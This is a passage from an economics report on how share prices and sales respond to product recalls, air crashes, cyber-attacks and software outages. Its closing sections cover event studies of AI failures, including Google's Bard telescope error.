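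Javadinia, Gill and Jayachandran (2023) studied 497 large recalls by six vehicle makers and found that investors penalized a firm less for a recall when recent recalls elsewhere in the industry had been large, dangerous or widely reported. This effect was stronger for firms with a good reputation for reliability. So a carmaker has less to lose from a defect when its rivals are recalling cars too.

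### How severity changes the loss

Outside the car industry, the size of the loss depends heavily on how dangerous the defect is and what the firm has to do about it. Davidson and Worrell (1992) found larger losses when firms had to replace a product or take it back than when they only had to check or repair it. Thomsen and McKenzie (2001) found significant losses after food recalls for serious hazards and none after recalls for minor ones. Medical devices are a partial exception, since Thirumalai and Sinha (2011) found no significant average loss after device recalls, even though a faulty device can kill a patient.

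Bernon and colleagues compared severity across industries. They searched the *Wall Street Journal* for recalls between 2005 and 2014 and sorted them by the harm the product could do.

| Hazard | Recalls | Average CAR over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Death or severe injury | 46 | −6.72% |
| Temporary illness, or minor to moderate injury | 55 | −1.07% |
| No likely threat to health, but a breach of the rules | 167 | −0.54% |
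| Unclassified | 28 | −3.41% |

The most dangerous recalls cost shareholders more than the other two classes by a statistically significant margin, while those two classes don't differ significantly from each other. Much of the difference may come from the drug industry, which accounts for 24 of the 46 most dangerous recalls, compared with only 4 for cars. Drug recalls cost shareholders 4.6% on average, and car recalls 0.8%.

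A drug company may have to withdraw a product permanently after ten to fifteen years of development and then defend itself in court. Merck did so over its painkiller Vioxx, at an estimated legal cost of more than $7.7 billion. A carmaker, by contrast, can usually have dealers replace the faulty part. Shareholder losses from recalls of food, electronics and toys weren't statistically distinguishable from zero, though the samples were small.

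The losses were also very unequal. The median CAR for the 296 recalls was −0.22%, about an eighth of the mean, and shares did better than the model predicted in 38% of cases. In dollars, the mean loss was $363 million and the median was $56 million. One recall cost shareholders $37 billion, about a third of the sample's net loss.

Nearly all the financial reason to avoid recalls comes from the small chance of a disastrous one, so a manager who has been through a few ordinary recalls could reasonably conclude that they barely matter. Even the median loss may be too high an estimate for recalls in general, because most never appear in a major newspaper.

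Kini and colleagues used regulators' records to compile a broader sample of 816 US recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. They too needed a press report to date each announcement. The average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over an eleven-day window was −1.72%, a loss of about $286 million, which is close to what Bernon and colleagues found over three days.

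The results vary too much for one figure to summarise them. Astvansh and colleagues report that most studies find a loss, with averages from about −0.2% to −17.36%, while some find no effect and one, on food recalls, found a gain of 6.06%. The −17.36% comes from a 2004 study of Firestone tyres and the Ford Explorer, for which Bernon and colleagues quote −10.57%. Nobody had yet combined the results in a meta-analysis, and most of the marketing research covered cars, food and consumer goods in the United States. It is fairly well established that recalls tend to cause losses for shareholders, but the size of the loss depends on the product, the hazard and the period measured.

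### How many customers leave

If the reputational penalty is lost business, sales should fall after a recall, and they often do. Pozo and Schroeder cite a study of frankfurters recalled because of *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium. Sales of the recalled brands dropped by 22–23%, while sales of other brands rose. Kini and colleagues compared recalling firms with similar firms that had no recalls, and found that the recalling firms' sales declined significantly over the next one to two years.

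The loss seems to fall on particular products more than on the company as a whole. Giannetti and Srinivasan (2021) followed 124 high-selling car models in the United States from 2006 to 2015. A model sold less when other models of the same make had been recalled in the previous year, but recalls across the parent manufacturer, which may own several makes, had no detectable effect. A manufacturer with several makes can therefore contain some of the damage.

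Firms with a reputation for reliability seem to lose more from recalls. Topaloglu and Gokalp (2018) studied 390 car models and found that severe recalls reduced sales more for everyday models than for luxury ones, and most for everyday models with high reliability ratings. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, but it also means a firm whose customers expect little has less reason to improve.

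Many customers come back after a recall. Byun, Duhan and Dass (2020) examined a retailer's loyalty-card records for 31 recalls and identified 1,919 regular buyers of the recalled products. Within three months, 62% of them had bought the same product again.

### Recalling early or waiting

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that investors may punish a firm for recalling a defective product before anyone reports a safety incident. They studied 153 US recalls of consumer goods between 1996 and 2007. When firms acted before any reported incident, their shares had an average abnormal return of −0.59% on the day of the recall. When firms acted after an incident, the average was slightly positive and not statistically significant. They suggested that investors take an early recall as a sign that the firm expects large losses.

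Another explanation is that investors in the second group had already heard the bad news. If reports of injuries reduced the share price weeks before the recall, a one-day window would miss that loss. The smaller loss at the announcement therefore doesn't show that waiting costs shareholders less overall.

Other short-run studies disagree on whether shareholders lose more when a firm waits to recall a product or is ordered to do so. Zhao and colleagues found that investors in China punished firms more for waiting. Davidson and Worrell found larger losses when a government ordered the recall, but Rupp (2001) did not. In Bernon and colleagues' sample, firms that acted early lost 1.1% and firms that waited lost 2.5%, but returns varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

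Liu, Shankar and Yun studied the longer-term effects of 280 car recalls. In the five days around the announcement, it made no difference to firm value whether the carmaker had acted voluntarily or under pressure from the regulator. In the long run, firms lost less if they had acted voluntarily or repaired a larger share of the affected cars. The Marketing Science Institute concludes from the study, in *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, that voluntary recalls and repairs are best for both shareholders and customers.

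This doesn't flatly contradict Chen and colleagues, because the two studies compared different things in different industries, and a voluntary recall can still come after people have been hurt. Long-run returns are also harder to interpret, since much else affects a firm in the meantime, and the carmakers that recall voluntarily may simply be better run. Together, the studies suggest that concern for this week's share price gives a manager a reason to keep quiet about a defect, but that a manager who will still be there in several years has a reason to disclose it.

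Firms have the strongest incentive to keep quiet about a defect when it is hard to notice. Suppose that an early recall would cost the $50 billion firm 0.59% of its value, or $295 million, and that a recall after an accident would cost it $750 million. Waiting then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 39%. Heavier penalties for firms that are caught would weaken this incentive, as would making defects easier to find.

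How a firm pays its chief executive may also affect how it handles a recall. Liu, Liu and Luo (2016) studied 170 recalls of consumer goods and found that firms whose chief executives had stronger share-based incentives were more likely to offer customers a full remedy, such as a refund or replacement, while those that paid them more in cash were less likely to. Regulators can also limit firms' choices by setting deadlines. Astvansh and colleagues calculated from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records that firms took 61 days on average to recall a product after learning of a possible defect, and one took 895 days.

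### What a recall does to other firms

Economists call the effect of one firm's failure on other firms a spillover. Spillovers strengthen the incentive to be reliable if customers switch to a careful rival, but weaken it if customers avoid the whole industry.

In 2007, American toy sellers recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China and contaminated with lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found that sales of the affected types of toy fell that Christmas. Manufacturers with no recalls also sold fewer toys for infants and preschool children, presumably because parents couldn't tell which of the remaining toys were safe.

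Zhao and colleagues describe a similar reaction to contaminated spinach in the United States. Shoppers couldn't identify the supplier, so they avoided all raw spinach. During Toyota's quality problems, by contrast, everyone could see which cars were Toyotas.

A scandal at one firm can hurt its rivals even when buyers know which firm was at fault. In September 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Bachmann and colleagues compared the American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart with those of non-German carmakers, and found that the scandal had reduced the other German brands' sales. They attributed the loss mainly to the shared reputation of German carmakers. Buyers' move away from diesel added to the loss, while customers who left Volkswagen for another German brand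 offset part of it.

Share prices show some spillover too. In the sample of Kini and colleagues, rivals' shares fell slightly on average, and they fell further when the recalling firm's shares fell further. Shares in important suppliers fell 1.23% over eleven days, with larger losses for suppliers that had invested specifically to serve the recalling firm. Liu and Varki (2021), studying 105 major car recalls, found that rivals lost more when the recalling firm was known for reliability, perhaps because investors thought that if a reliable firm could have a major recall, any firm could. Rivals with good records of their own lost less.

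Sometimes rivals do gain. Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied Toyota's 2009 and 2010 recalls of cars that accelerated without warning. About half of the competing premium brands and 36% of the cheaper ones cut their prices, by $850 on average. Sales rose at 86% of the premium brands, but the cheaper ones gained nothing or lost sales. Giannetti and Srinivasan found that a car model sold more after recalls by other manufacturers from the same country, the opposite of what happened to the German brands.

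The difference may lie in what customers learn from the failure. An ordinary recall concerns one company's part, so buyers can choose a competitor's car. The Volkswagen scandal raised doubts about diesel engines and about the honesty of an industry that had advertised its engineering, and buyers couldn't tell from a car's brand whether those doubts applied to it.

### Whether firms become more reliable

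A penalty serves its purpose only if firms respond by making better products. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) tested whether carmakers do, using data on 27 makes sold in the United States between 1995 and 2011. When a make recalled more cars relative to its sales, it tended to have fewer recalls and injuries afterwards. Its cars also had fewer reported problems, which statistically accounted for the drop in recalls and injuries.

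The finding is encouraging, but it has two weaknesses as evidence for a market penalty. A make that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if nobody changes anything. Engineers also learn from a recall what went wrong, so they may fix it whether or not the share price fell. To separate the effect of the share price from these other explanations, researchers would have to show that firms improved more after larger losses in value, but Kalaignanam and colleagues related the improvement to the number of cars recalled instead.

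Kini and colleagues examined firms' spending after a recall. The clearest response was an attempt to repair the brand, with advertising rising relative to similar firms. Research and development (R&D), capital spending and inventories showed no consistent change, though quality control could have improved without showing up in those accounts.

Firms can also try to influence the regulator. Singh and Grewal studied 16 vehicle manufacturers from 2008 to 2016 and found that the ones that spent more on lobbying the road-safety regulator had fewer recalls, both voluntary and forced. The effect was weaker when there were more deaths or more press coverage. Giannetti and Srinivasan (2022) studied 86 medical device makers and found that firms that lobbied the FDA more put less emphasis on product safety and had more recalls. If lobbying lowers the chance that a defect leads to a recall, it lowers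 the expected penalty without making the product safer.

A firm's circumstances influence how careful it is to begin with. Kini and colleagues found more recalls at firms with heavy debts, as theory predicts for companies that may not survive long enough to benefit from their reputations. They also found more at firms with larger market shares, which may worry less about losing customers. Concern for the share price can itself reduce quality. Bendig and colleagues (2018) found that firms that bought back their own shares, a common way of supporting the price, had more recalls two years later.

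The car industry does seem to face a trade-off between capability and reliability, though the evidence so far doesn't show that firms give up capability to gain reliability. Cockrell and colleagues (2024) compared 29 makes over 11 years and found that the more radical the innovations in a make's cars, the more recalls it was likely to have the following year. The risk seems to come from selling new technology rather than from research spending, since Kini and colleagues found fewer recalls at firms that spent more on R&D relative to their size.

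The most direct evidence comes from medical devices, whose makers must apply to the FDA before selling a new product. Ball, Macher and Stern found that a firm's own recalls slowed its applications for new products, while its competitors' recalls sped them up. The recalling firm gave up some innovation, at least for a time, though perhaps only because its engineers were busy with repairs. Its competitors used the opening to bring out new products, so even if a recall makes one firm more cautious, it can lead others to hurry.

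## Air crashes, data breaches and software outages

An air crash is hard to miss, whereas a car owner may never learn that a part is defective. Public investigators then look for the cause of the crash and publish what they find. Crashes therefore come close to meeting two of the conditions for a market penalty, which are that people notice the failure and can trace it to a firm. Cyber-attacks and software outages vary more in who notices them and who gets hurt.

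### Crashes and the finding of fault

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Borenstein and Zimmerman studied 74 serious accidents at US airlines between 1960 and 1985. On the first trading day after an accident, the airline's shares had an average abnormal return of about −1%. For a typical airline of the time, this was a loss of a few million dollars, far less than the accident cost everyone affected. Insurers paid most of the claims and replaced the aircraft, so shareholders bore only the uninsured losses.

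Passengers didn't react strongly either. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that accidents before 1978, when the US government began deregulating fares and routes, were followed by almost no drop in the airline's traffic. The estimated drop after deregulation was larger, about 15% of one month's traffic, but there had been too few accidents to measure it precisely.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, divided dozens of crashes from the 1960s to the 1980s into those that were the airline's fault, for example through pilot error, and those that weren't. The airline's shares fell by about 2.2% on average when it was at fault, and did not fall significantly when it wasn't. If half of all crashes are the airline's fault, the average fall would be about 1.1%, close to the figure for accidents of every kind. A small average fall can therefore include a larger one for the airlines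 at fault.

Mitchell and Maloney attributed somewhat less than half of that penalty to higher insurance premiums and the rest to lost reputation. So insurance doesn't remove the airline's incentive to be careful, as long as insurers charge more after a crash that was the airline's fault.

Investors can treat the two kinds of crash differently only if they have a good idea of who was to blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline crashes and names a probable cause. It can't fine anyone, and courts can't admit its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Its final report usually takes a year or more, and the share price moves long before then. Investors presumably judge from early evidence, such as the weather and the flight recorders, knowing that an official finding will follow. An airline that wrongly blames the weather can expect that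 finding to contradict it. AI companies rarely face an outside investigation of this kind.

Travellers can also tell which airline crashed, so its rivals may benefit. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found that after a crash, investors favoured rivals that shared many routes with the airline over those that shared few. They concluded that some passengers switch airlines, while others fly less.

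Fault matters for aircraft makers too. In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987), Andrew Chalk found that manufacturers lost close to 4% of their value on average after crashes in which the aircraft itself was under suspicion, and nothing significant after other crashes. His earlier paper, *Market Forces and Aircraft Safety* (1986), examined the 1979 Chicago crash of a DC-10 that had lost an engine. Shares in its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell by more than he could explain through liability and regulation. Investigators later traced the engine's loss to damage from American Airlines' maintenance, though they also criticised the design. A firm can therefore lose value on early suspicion even if it turns out to be only partly responsible.

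### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing committed to fitting new engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s.

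The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles, and Boeing added software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

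Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Regulators might have required it if MCAS had been more prominent, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Using both sensors would have added little to the cost of each aircraft. The larger commercial risks were delaying the MAX and making it less attractive to airlines.

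The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. Boeing's shares fell by more than 6% that day, but on 1 March 2019 they closed at a record high. Between those dates, much of the public discussion was about the airline's maintenance and its pilots. According to the committee's report, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated in an internal analysis in December 2018 that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

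On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Boeing lost about 11% of its market value in two trading days, or roughly $27 billion. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation and concessions to airlines.

Most of this bill came from the grounding, which regulators had ordered. Airlines had few alternatives, since Airbus had already sold years of its future production. Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge in 2021 for $2.5 billion, of which about $1.77 billion went to its airline customers and $500 million to the victims' families. Many families also reached separate settlements. The losses made the original shortcut a terrible investment. But the market penalty after the first crash disappeared within five months, even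 though the design fault remained.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Boeing's customers could demand compensation because they had contracts and expected to buy more aircraft. People harmed by a firm they don't deal with can't threaten to take their business elsewhere. Two studies of corporate wrongdoing suggest that investors closely consider whether the people harmed do business with the firm.

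Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, examined 478 violations by listed US companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value fell significantly, but by about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, which left almost no reputational penalty. The people who live near a polluting factory may never buy what it makes, and the customers who do still get the same product.

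*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) reported a quite different result for about 40 British firms punished for breaking financial rules between 2001 and 2011. In addition to the fines, shareholders bore reputational losses from lower expected future business, which averaged nearly nine times the fines. British regulators published most cases only after reaching a decision, so the researchers could measure the response to the offence and the penalty together, without a long series of leaks and allegations.

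These losses occurred only when a firm had harmed its customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, as when a bank had weak controls against money laundering, the share price didn't fall significantly. The sample is small, but this comparison is more informative than one between polluters in one country and banks in another, because the same regulators investigated both groups of firms.

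Harming outsiders can still be very expensive for a firm if the law makes it pay. BP's shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded at its oil well in April 2010, and the company eventually estimated its costs at about $65 billion, mostly for the clean-up, damages and fines. Few of the fishermen and hotel owners affected could have punished BP by buying petrol elsewhere.

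### What investors make of cyber-attacks

Data breaches can harm customers, outsiders or both, and researchers disagree about whether the average attack costs shareholders money. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) gives the larger estimate, based on 776 attacks on listed US firms between 2012 and 2022. The firms lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day the news came out and $619 million over three days.

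Firms lost more when an attack was severe or when major news organisations covered it. They also lost more after a first attack than after later ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali think that reforms after the first attack restore investors' confidence, but investors may instead have come to expect less of these firms. Firms with stronger data privacy systems lost more, much as recalls cost more for carmakers with a good reputation.

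*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, covers the same years with a different sample, drawn from newswire headlines. It finds an average abnormal return of −0.89%. The loss looks highly significant with ordinary standard errors, but it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after two corrections that leave the estimate itself unchanged.

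One correction deals with event-induced variance. A share that normally moves by 1.5% a day might move by 3% on the day of an attack, because investors disagree about what the news means. A researcher who estimates the share's variability from the quiet period before the attack will then get a standard error half as large as it should be, so a t-statistic of 4 should be 2. The corrected test measures the variation among firms during the event.

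The other correction deals with cross-correlation, the same problem that the Takata airbag recalls raised. The victims are often similar firms whose shares move together, and one attack may affect the whole market. If N is the number of attacks and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns, the corrected statistic is

t × √((1 − r) / (1 + (N − 1)r)).

Even a tiny r matters when N is large. The table applies the formula to an invented study with 776 attacks and an initial t of 4.

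| Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent attacks | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 776 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 437 | 3.0 |
| 0.005 | 159 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 89 | 1.3 |

With a correlation of 0.01, even a million attacks would provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones. This correction matters most when announcements fall close together. Two attacks in different years share no trading days, so their abnormal returns should be almost unrelated. A researcher who estimates the correlation from how the firms' shares move on the same dates could therefore correct too much. The average loss may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than several hundred independent attacks would provide.

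Average dollar losses are also a poor measure of what a typical firm loses. Maréchal and colleagues estimate a median loss of $123 million per incident at US-listed firms, while data breaches cost $1.9 billion on average. The breach figure corresponds to a 1.3% fall in value, which implies that the average victim was worth almost $150 billion. A few very large companies can raise the average this much even if most victims lose little.

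Losses seem to depend on the type of attack. Maréchal and colleagues found significant losses only for data breaches, and firms in the health sector lost 5.2% on average. They found no significant effect for ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's files and demand payment. *Is Ransomware an Economically Distinct Attack Type?*, by Gurjar, Manatova and colleagues, also reports on an older study of 43 breaches, which found a fall of about 5.4% when the breach exposed confidential data but no significant average effect across all 43.

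This pattern fits the idea that harm to customers is what damages a firm's reputation. Stolen medical records hurt patients, while ransomware often mainly disrupts the attacked firm's own operations. But health companies also face special privacy laws, so investors may have been expecting fines as well as lost business.

Gurjar and colleagues studied 44 ransomware attacks on listed firms between 2016 and 2024 because they expected investors to react more strongly when the costs fell directly on the firm. They found no sustained share-price penalty. Their test estimates each share's variability from prices before the attack, which tends to exaggerate significance, so that choice is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The casino company MGM reported losing $100 million to business interruption after a ransomware attack, but a loss of that size may be hard to detect in a large company's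 share price.

The 2017 Equifax breach is a harder case. Equifax collects credit records and sells them to lenders, so most of the roughly 147 million people whose data the attackers stole were not its customers. Equifax's shares still fell by about a third in just over a week. But the lenders largely stayed, revenue rose slightly in 2018, and the shares recovered within about two years. A 2019 settlement with regulators, of up to $700 million, did more lasting damage.

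### CrowdStrike and customers who stayed

Customers feel an outage immediately, unlike a breach. Gurjar and colleagues cite a study of 213 computer system failures at firms in the 1990s, which found that share prices fell by an average of about 2% over two days. Two later outages at software suppliers were much bigger, and show how much a supplier can depend on the customers it has let down.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024 it released an update that made the software try to read a 21st input value when only 20 existed. Microsoft estimated that the error crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers without first trying it on a small group, and its automatic checks had missed the fault.

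The shares lost more than a third of their value, about $30 billion, in two weeks. The Nasdaq index fell about 6% in the same period, so the wider market explains only a small part of the loss. By November the shares were back above their pre-outage price.

Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed. The company reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, and its total revenue grew 29% in the financial year that included the outage. It offered customers additional products and flexible terms, which slowed growth for several quarters. Large organisations also find it slow and risky to replace security software across thousands of machines. An event study ending in early August 2024 would have recorded a steep fall in the share price, but much of what investors feared did not happen.

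The outage cost other people much more than it cost CrowdStrike in lost sales. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited any damages to a few million dollars, but in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of Delta's lawsuit to proceed. Stranded passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, also sued, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case that June because a law on airline regulation overrode their claims.

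CrowdStrike began to release these updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them, even though few customers had left. It gave up a little capability for reliability, since a delayed update leaves computers open to a new attack for longer.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a failure in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, disrupted Outlook, Teams and the Copilot AI assistant for about 24 hours. The outage affected governments, airlines and hospitals. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also had trouble with the tools that connect their products to Microsoft 365.

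Microsoft traced the problem to a software defect it had introduced in July. According to ITPro's *Satya Nadella issues apology to customers in wake of Microsoft 365 outage*, engineers had seen signs of the defect during that update, but their load tests missed it because test traffic differed from real traffic. The defect did no visible harm for four months, until demand surged while about 14% of the relevant server capacity was already out of service for another reason.

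Investors hardly reacted to the outage at first. Mint's *Microsoft shares defy massive global outage, close higher on Friday* reports that the shares were down 2.5% to 3% before trading opened on Friday 13 November but finished the day 0.17% higher. The outage had begun during Thursday's trading, so Friday's return doesn't capture the whole response.

On 1 December, Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said the outage would reduce revenue by between $200 million and nearly $500 million. Zoller and Stephan (2026), in *Microsoft-Aktie versucht sich an leichter Erholung*, report that this would cut growth in Microsoft's commercial 365 cloud business by one to two percentage points, after growth of 18% in the previous quarter. Microsoft's shares closed 2.41% lower that day.

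The announced cost is far too small to explain that fall. With about 7.4 billion shares outstanding, Microsoft lost roughly $87 billion in value, more than 170 times the upper estimate of the cost. Investors may have feared that customers would leave, or other news may have moved the price. Two days later the shares fell again, but IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Stock Drops as Encryption Fears Hit Big Tech* describes similar falls at Meta, Amazon and Alphabet that morning. Without an adjustment for the market, neither fall is good evidence of how the outage affected Microsoft's share price.

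The estimated cost of $500 million is about 0.014% of the value of a company worth $3.5 trillion, so on its own it would barely affect the share price. Shareholders in very large software companies may therefore do little to punish even a record outage, unless they expect it to drive customers away.

Customers don't recover much directly either. Businesses could claim credits of 25%, 50% or 100% depending on their downtime, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft May Give Business Customers Money For 36-Hour Outage*. They had to apply by 31 December, and Microsoft would take the credit off future bills rather than pay cash. A subscription credit isn't based on what a business loses when it can't use email for a day. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) links to an estimate of insurers' losses of $100 million to $700 million.

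Microsoft made reliability an urgent priority after a major outage. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) describes daily leadership meetings and a target of resolving future worldwide incidents within an hour. The engineering plans include shedding excess load and dividing traffic by region to limit how far a fault can spread. One executive told colleagues that the component responsible had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", so Microsoft had apparently tolerated small failures in a component that could cause a very large one.

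It is less clear whether Microsoft is giving up capability. Castro (2026), in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*, quotes two outside specialists who say that companies declaring a code red usually freeze unrelated projects and move engineers away from new features. Microsoft has not confirmed that it did this. One of the specialists, security executive George Gerchow, expects the difficulty to come a few months later, when the headlines have faded and managers want their engineers back for new products.

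## Share prices after AI failures

Economists have studied AI failures much less than recalls or cyber-attacks. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the broadest event study so far, examines 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and finds that they reduced firm value on average. Shares fell more at small firms than at large ones, and more after failures in later years than after earlier ones. Failures of accuracy cost shareholders the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

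That order fits Armour, Mayer and Polo's finding that British financial firms' shares fell only when the firms had harmed their own customers or investors. A wrong answer gives the customer a worse product, but a biased system may reject people who have never dealt with the firm that built it.

The ranking of the four types is less certain than the average fall, because each type has only a fraction of the 120 events. If each had 30 events and returns varied as much as they did after the recalls that Bernon and colleagues studied, the averages for two types would have to differ by almost four percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Correlation between the firms' abnormal returns, which Maréchal and colleagues corrected for in their study of cyber-attacks, would also weaken the evidence. If that correlation averaged only 0.01, 120 failures would provide about as much evidence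 as 55 independent ones, and a t-statistic of 2.5 would fall to about 1.7.

The effect of size is easier to explain, because the same cost is a smaller share of a larger firm's value, as with Microsoft's outage. The firms that train the leading models are among the largest in the world. Song and colleagues also focused mainly on firms that adopt AI services, so their results probably apply more to deployers than to model providers.

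### Five financial firms and a 21% loss

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger effect, an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04% after AI incidents at five US banks and financial services firms. That loss is three times the average after recalls of products that could kill or severely injure people, and nearly twice Boeing's loss in the two trading days after its second 737 MAX crash.

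The average of −21.04% is too fragile to use as an estimate of how much an AI failure normally lowers a firm's share price, because it covers only five firms and could depend almost entirely on one of them. For example, the average would be the same if four firms lost 2% each and the fifth lost 97%. If each firm counts as one observation, the average is statistically distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation of the five cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) is below about 17%. A bank's shares can also lose a fifth of their value for reasons unrelated to AI, as many American regional banks' shares did in March 2023 after the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

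Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the incidents lowered share prices across the financial industry by only 0.13% over three days. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck found an average three-day return of −0.176% for 526 announcements about AI by large European companies, even though these were not reports of failures.

Banks' accounts provide better evidence of costs than share prices do. McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that US banks that invested more in AI had higher operational losses relative to their assets. The losses came from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures, and included both rare, severe events and frequent, small ones. The relationship was stronger at banks with weak risk management. So firms that deploy unreliable AI seem to bear at least some of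 the cost directly, whether or not investors notice.

### Failures that investors miss or already expect

Event studies can include only failures that became news. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents the researchers could match to company filings. Event studies therefore rely on the press for their dates and samples. Since press coverage seems to increase losses from recalls and cyber-attacks, the average loss in these studies is probably larger than the average for all AI failures. Alfi and Cone (2026) point out in *Mapping the unknown* that the total cost is unknown because nobody tracks AI incidents and their costs consistently.

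US companies must warn investors about risks that matter to the share price. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had done so for 1,901 incidents, using language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk. In half of the cases, the company had never disclosed the relevant type of risk. Filings covered it for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Companies evidently expect to lose money from system failures but little from harms that no individual can sue over.

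According to Allmendinger and colleagues, a study by Jiang and others found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the firm had already disclosed the risk. One explanation is that investors had marked the shares down when they read the warning, so the firm's loss came earlier. Another is that investors forgive a firm that has been open with them. If so, a firm could protect its share price more cheaply by adding a paragraph to its annual report than by testing its product. The proportion of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and many of the warnings are generic.

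A failure could also lower a firm's share price by making investors demand a higher return for holding its shares. In standard finance theory, this happens only with risks that affect many firms at once, because investors can protect themselves against trouble at a single firm by owning shares in others. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for such an effect using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025.

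Shen sorted the coverage into kinds of risk, estimated how strongly each firm's shares moved with unexpected news of each kind, and tested whether the most sensitive shares earned different returns. The news yielded a usable series for only four of the seven kinds, which did not include system failures. Only the misinformation series had a reliable effect on returns. After standard adjustments, shares that rose most with this news earned about half a percentage point more per month than those at the other extreme. But the peaks in the series mostly coincided with news about AI regulation, and Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear government policy was. So for now, unreliability probably affects a firm's share price only if it reduces expected profits.

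### Google's Bard and General Motors' Cruise

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 with an advertisement that showed Bard answering a question about the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard said the telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken the first one with another telescope in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, the day Google held an event in Paris about AI in search. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

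| Date in 2023 | Alphabet | Nasdaq Composite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | +4.6% | +1.9% | +2.7% |
| 8 February | −7.7% | −1.7% | −6.0% |
| 9 February | −4.4% | −1.0% | −3.4% |
| Sum | −7.5% | −0.8% | −6.7% |

The shares fell far more than the market did, but the wrong answer can't have cost Google anything like $100 billion. Only selected testers could use Bard at the time, so no paying customer had relied on it. Competition is a more plausible explanation. On 7 February Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and at its own event the next day Google gave few details about when Bard would reach its search users. Search advertising had brought Google $162 billion in revenue the year before, so even a modest chance of losing that business would greatly reduce the company's value.

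Microsoft's presentation contained mistakes too. Within a week, the researcher Dmitri Brereton pointed out that Bing's summary of a clothing company's financial report included wrong figures, but Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably. Investors seem to have cared about Google's error mainly because it suggested that Google was behind. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups to speed up their work. By mid-May, Google's shares had recovered the loss.

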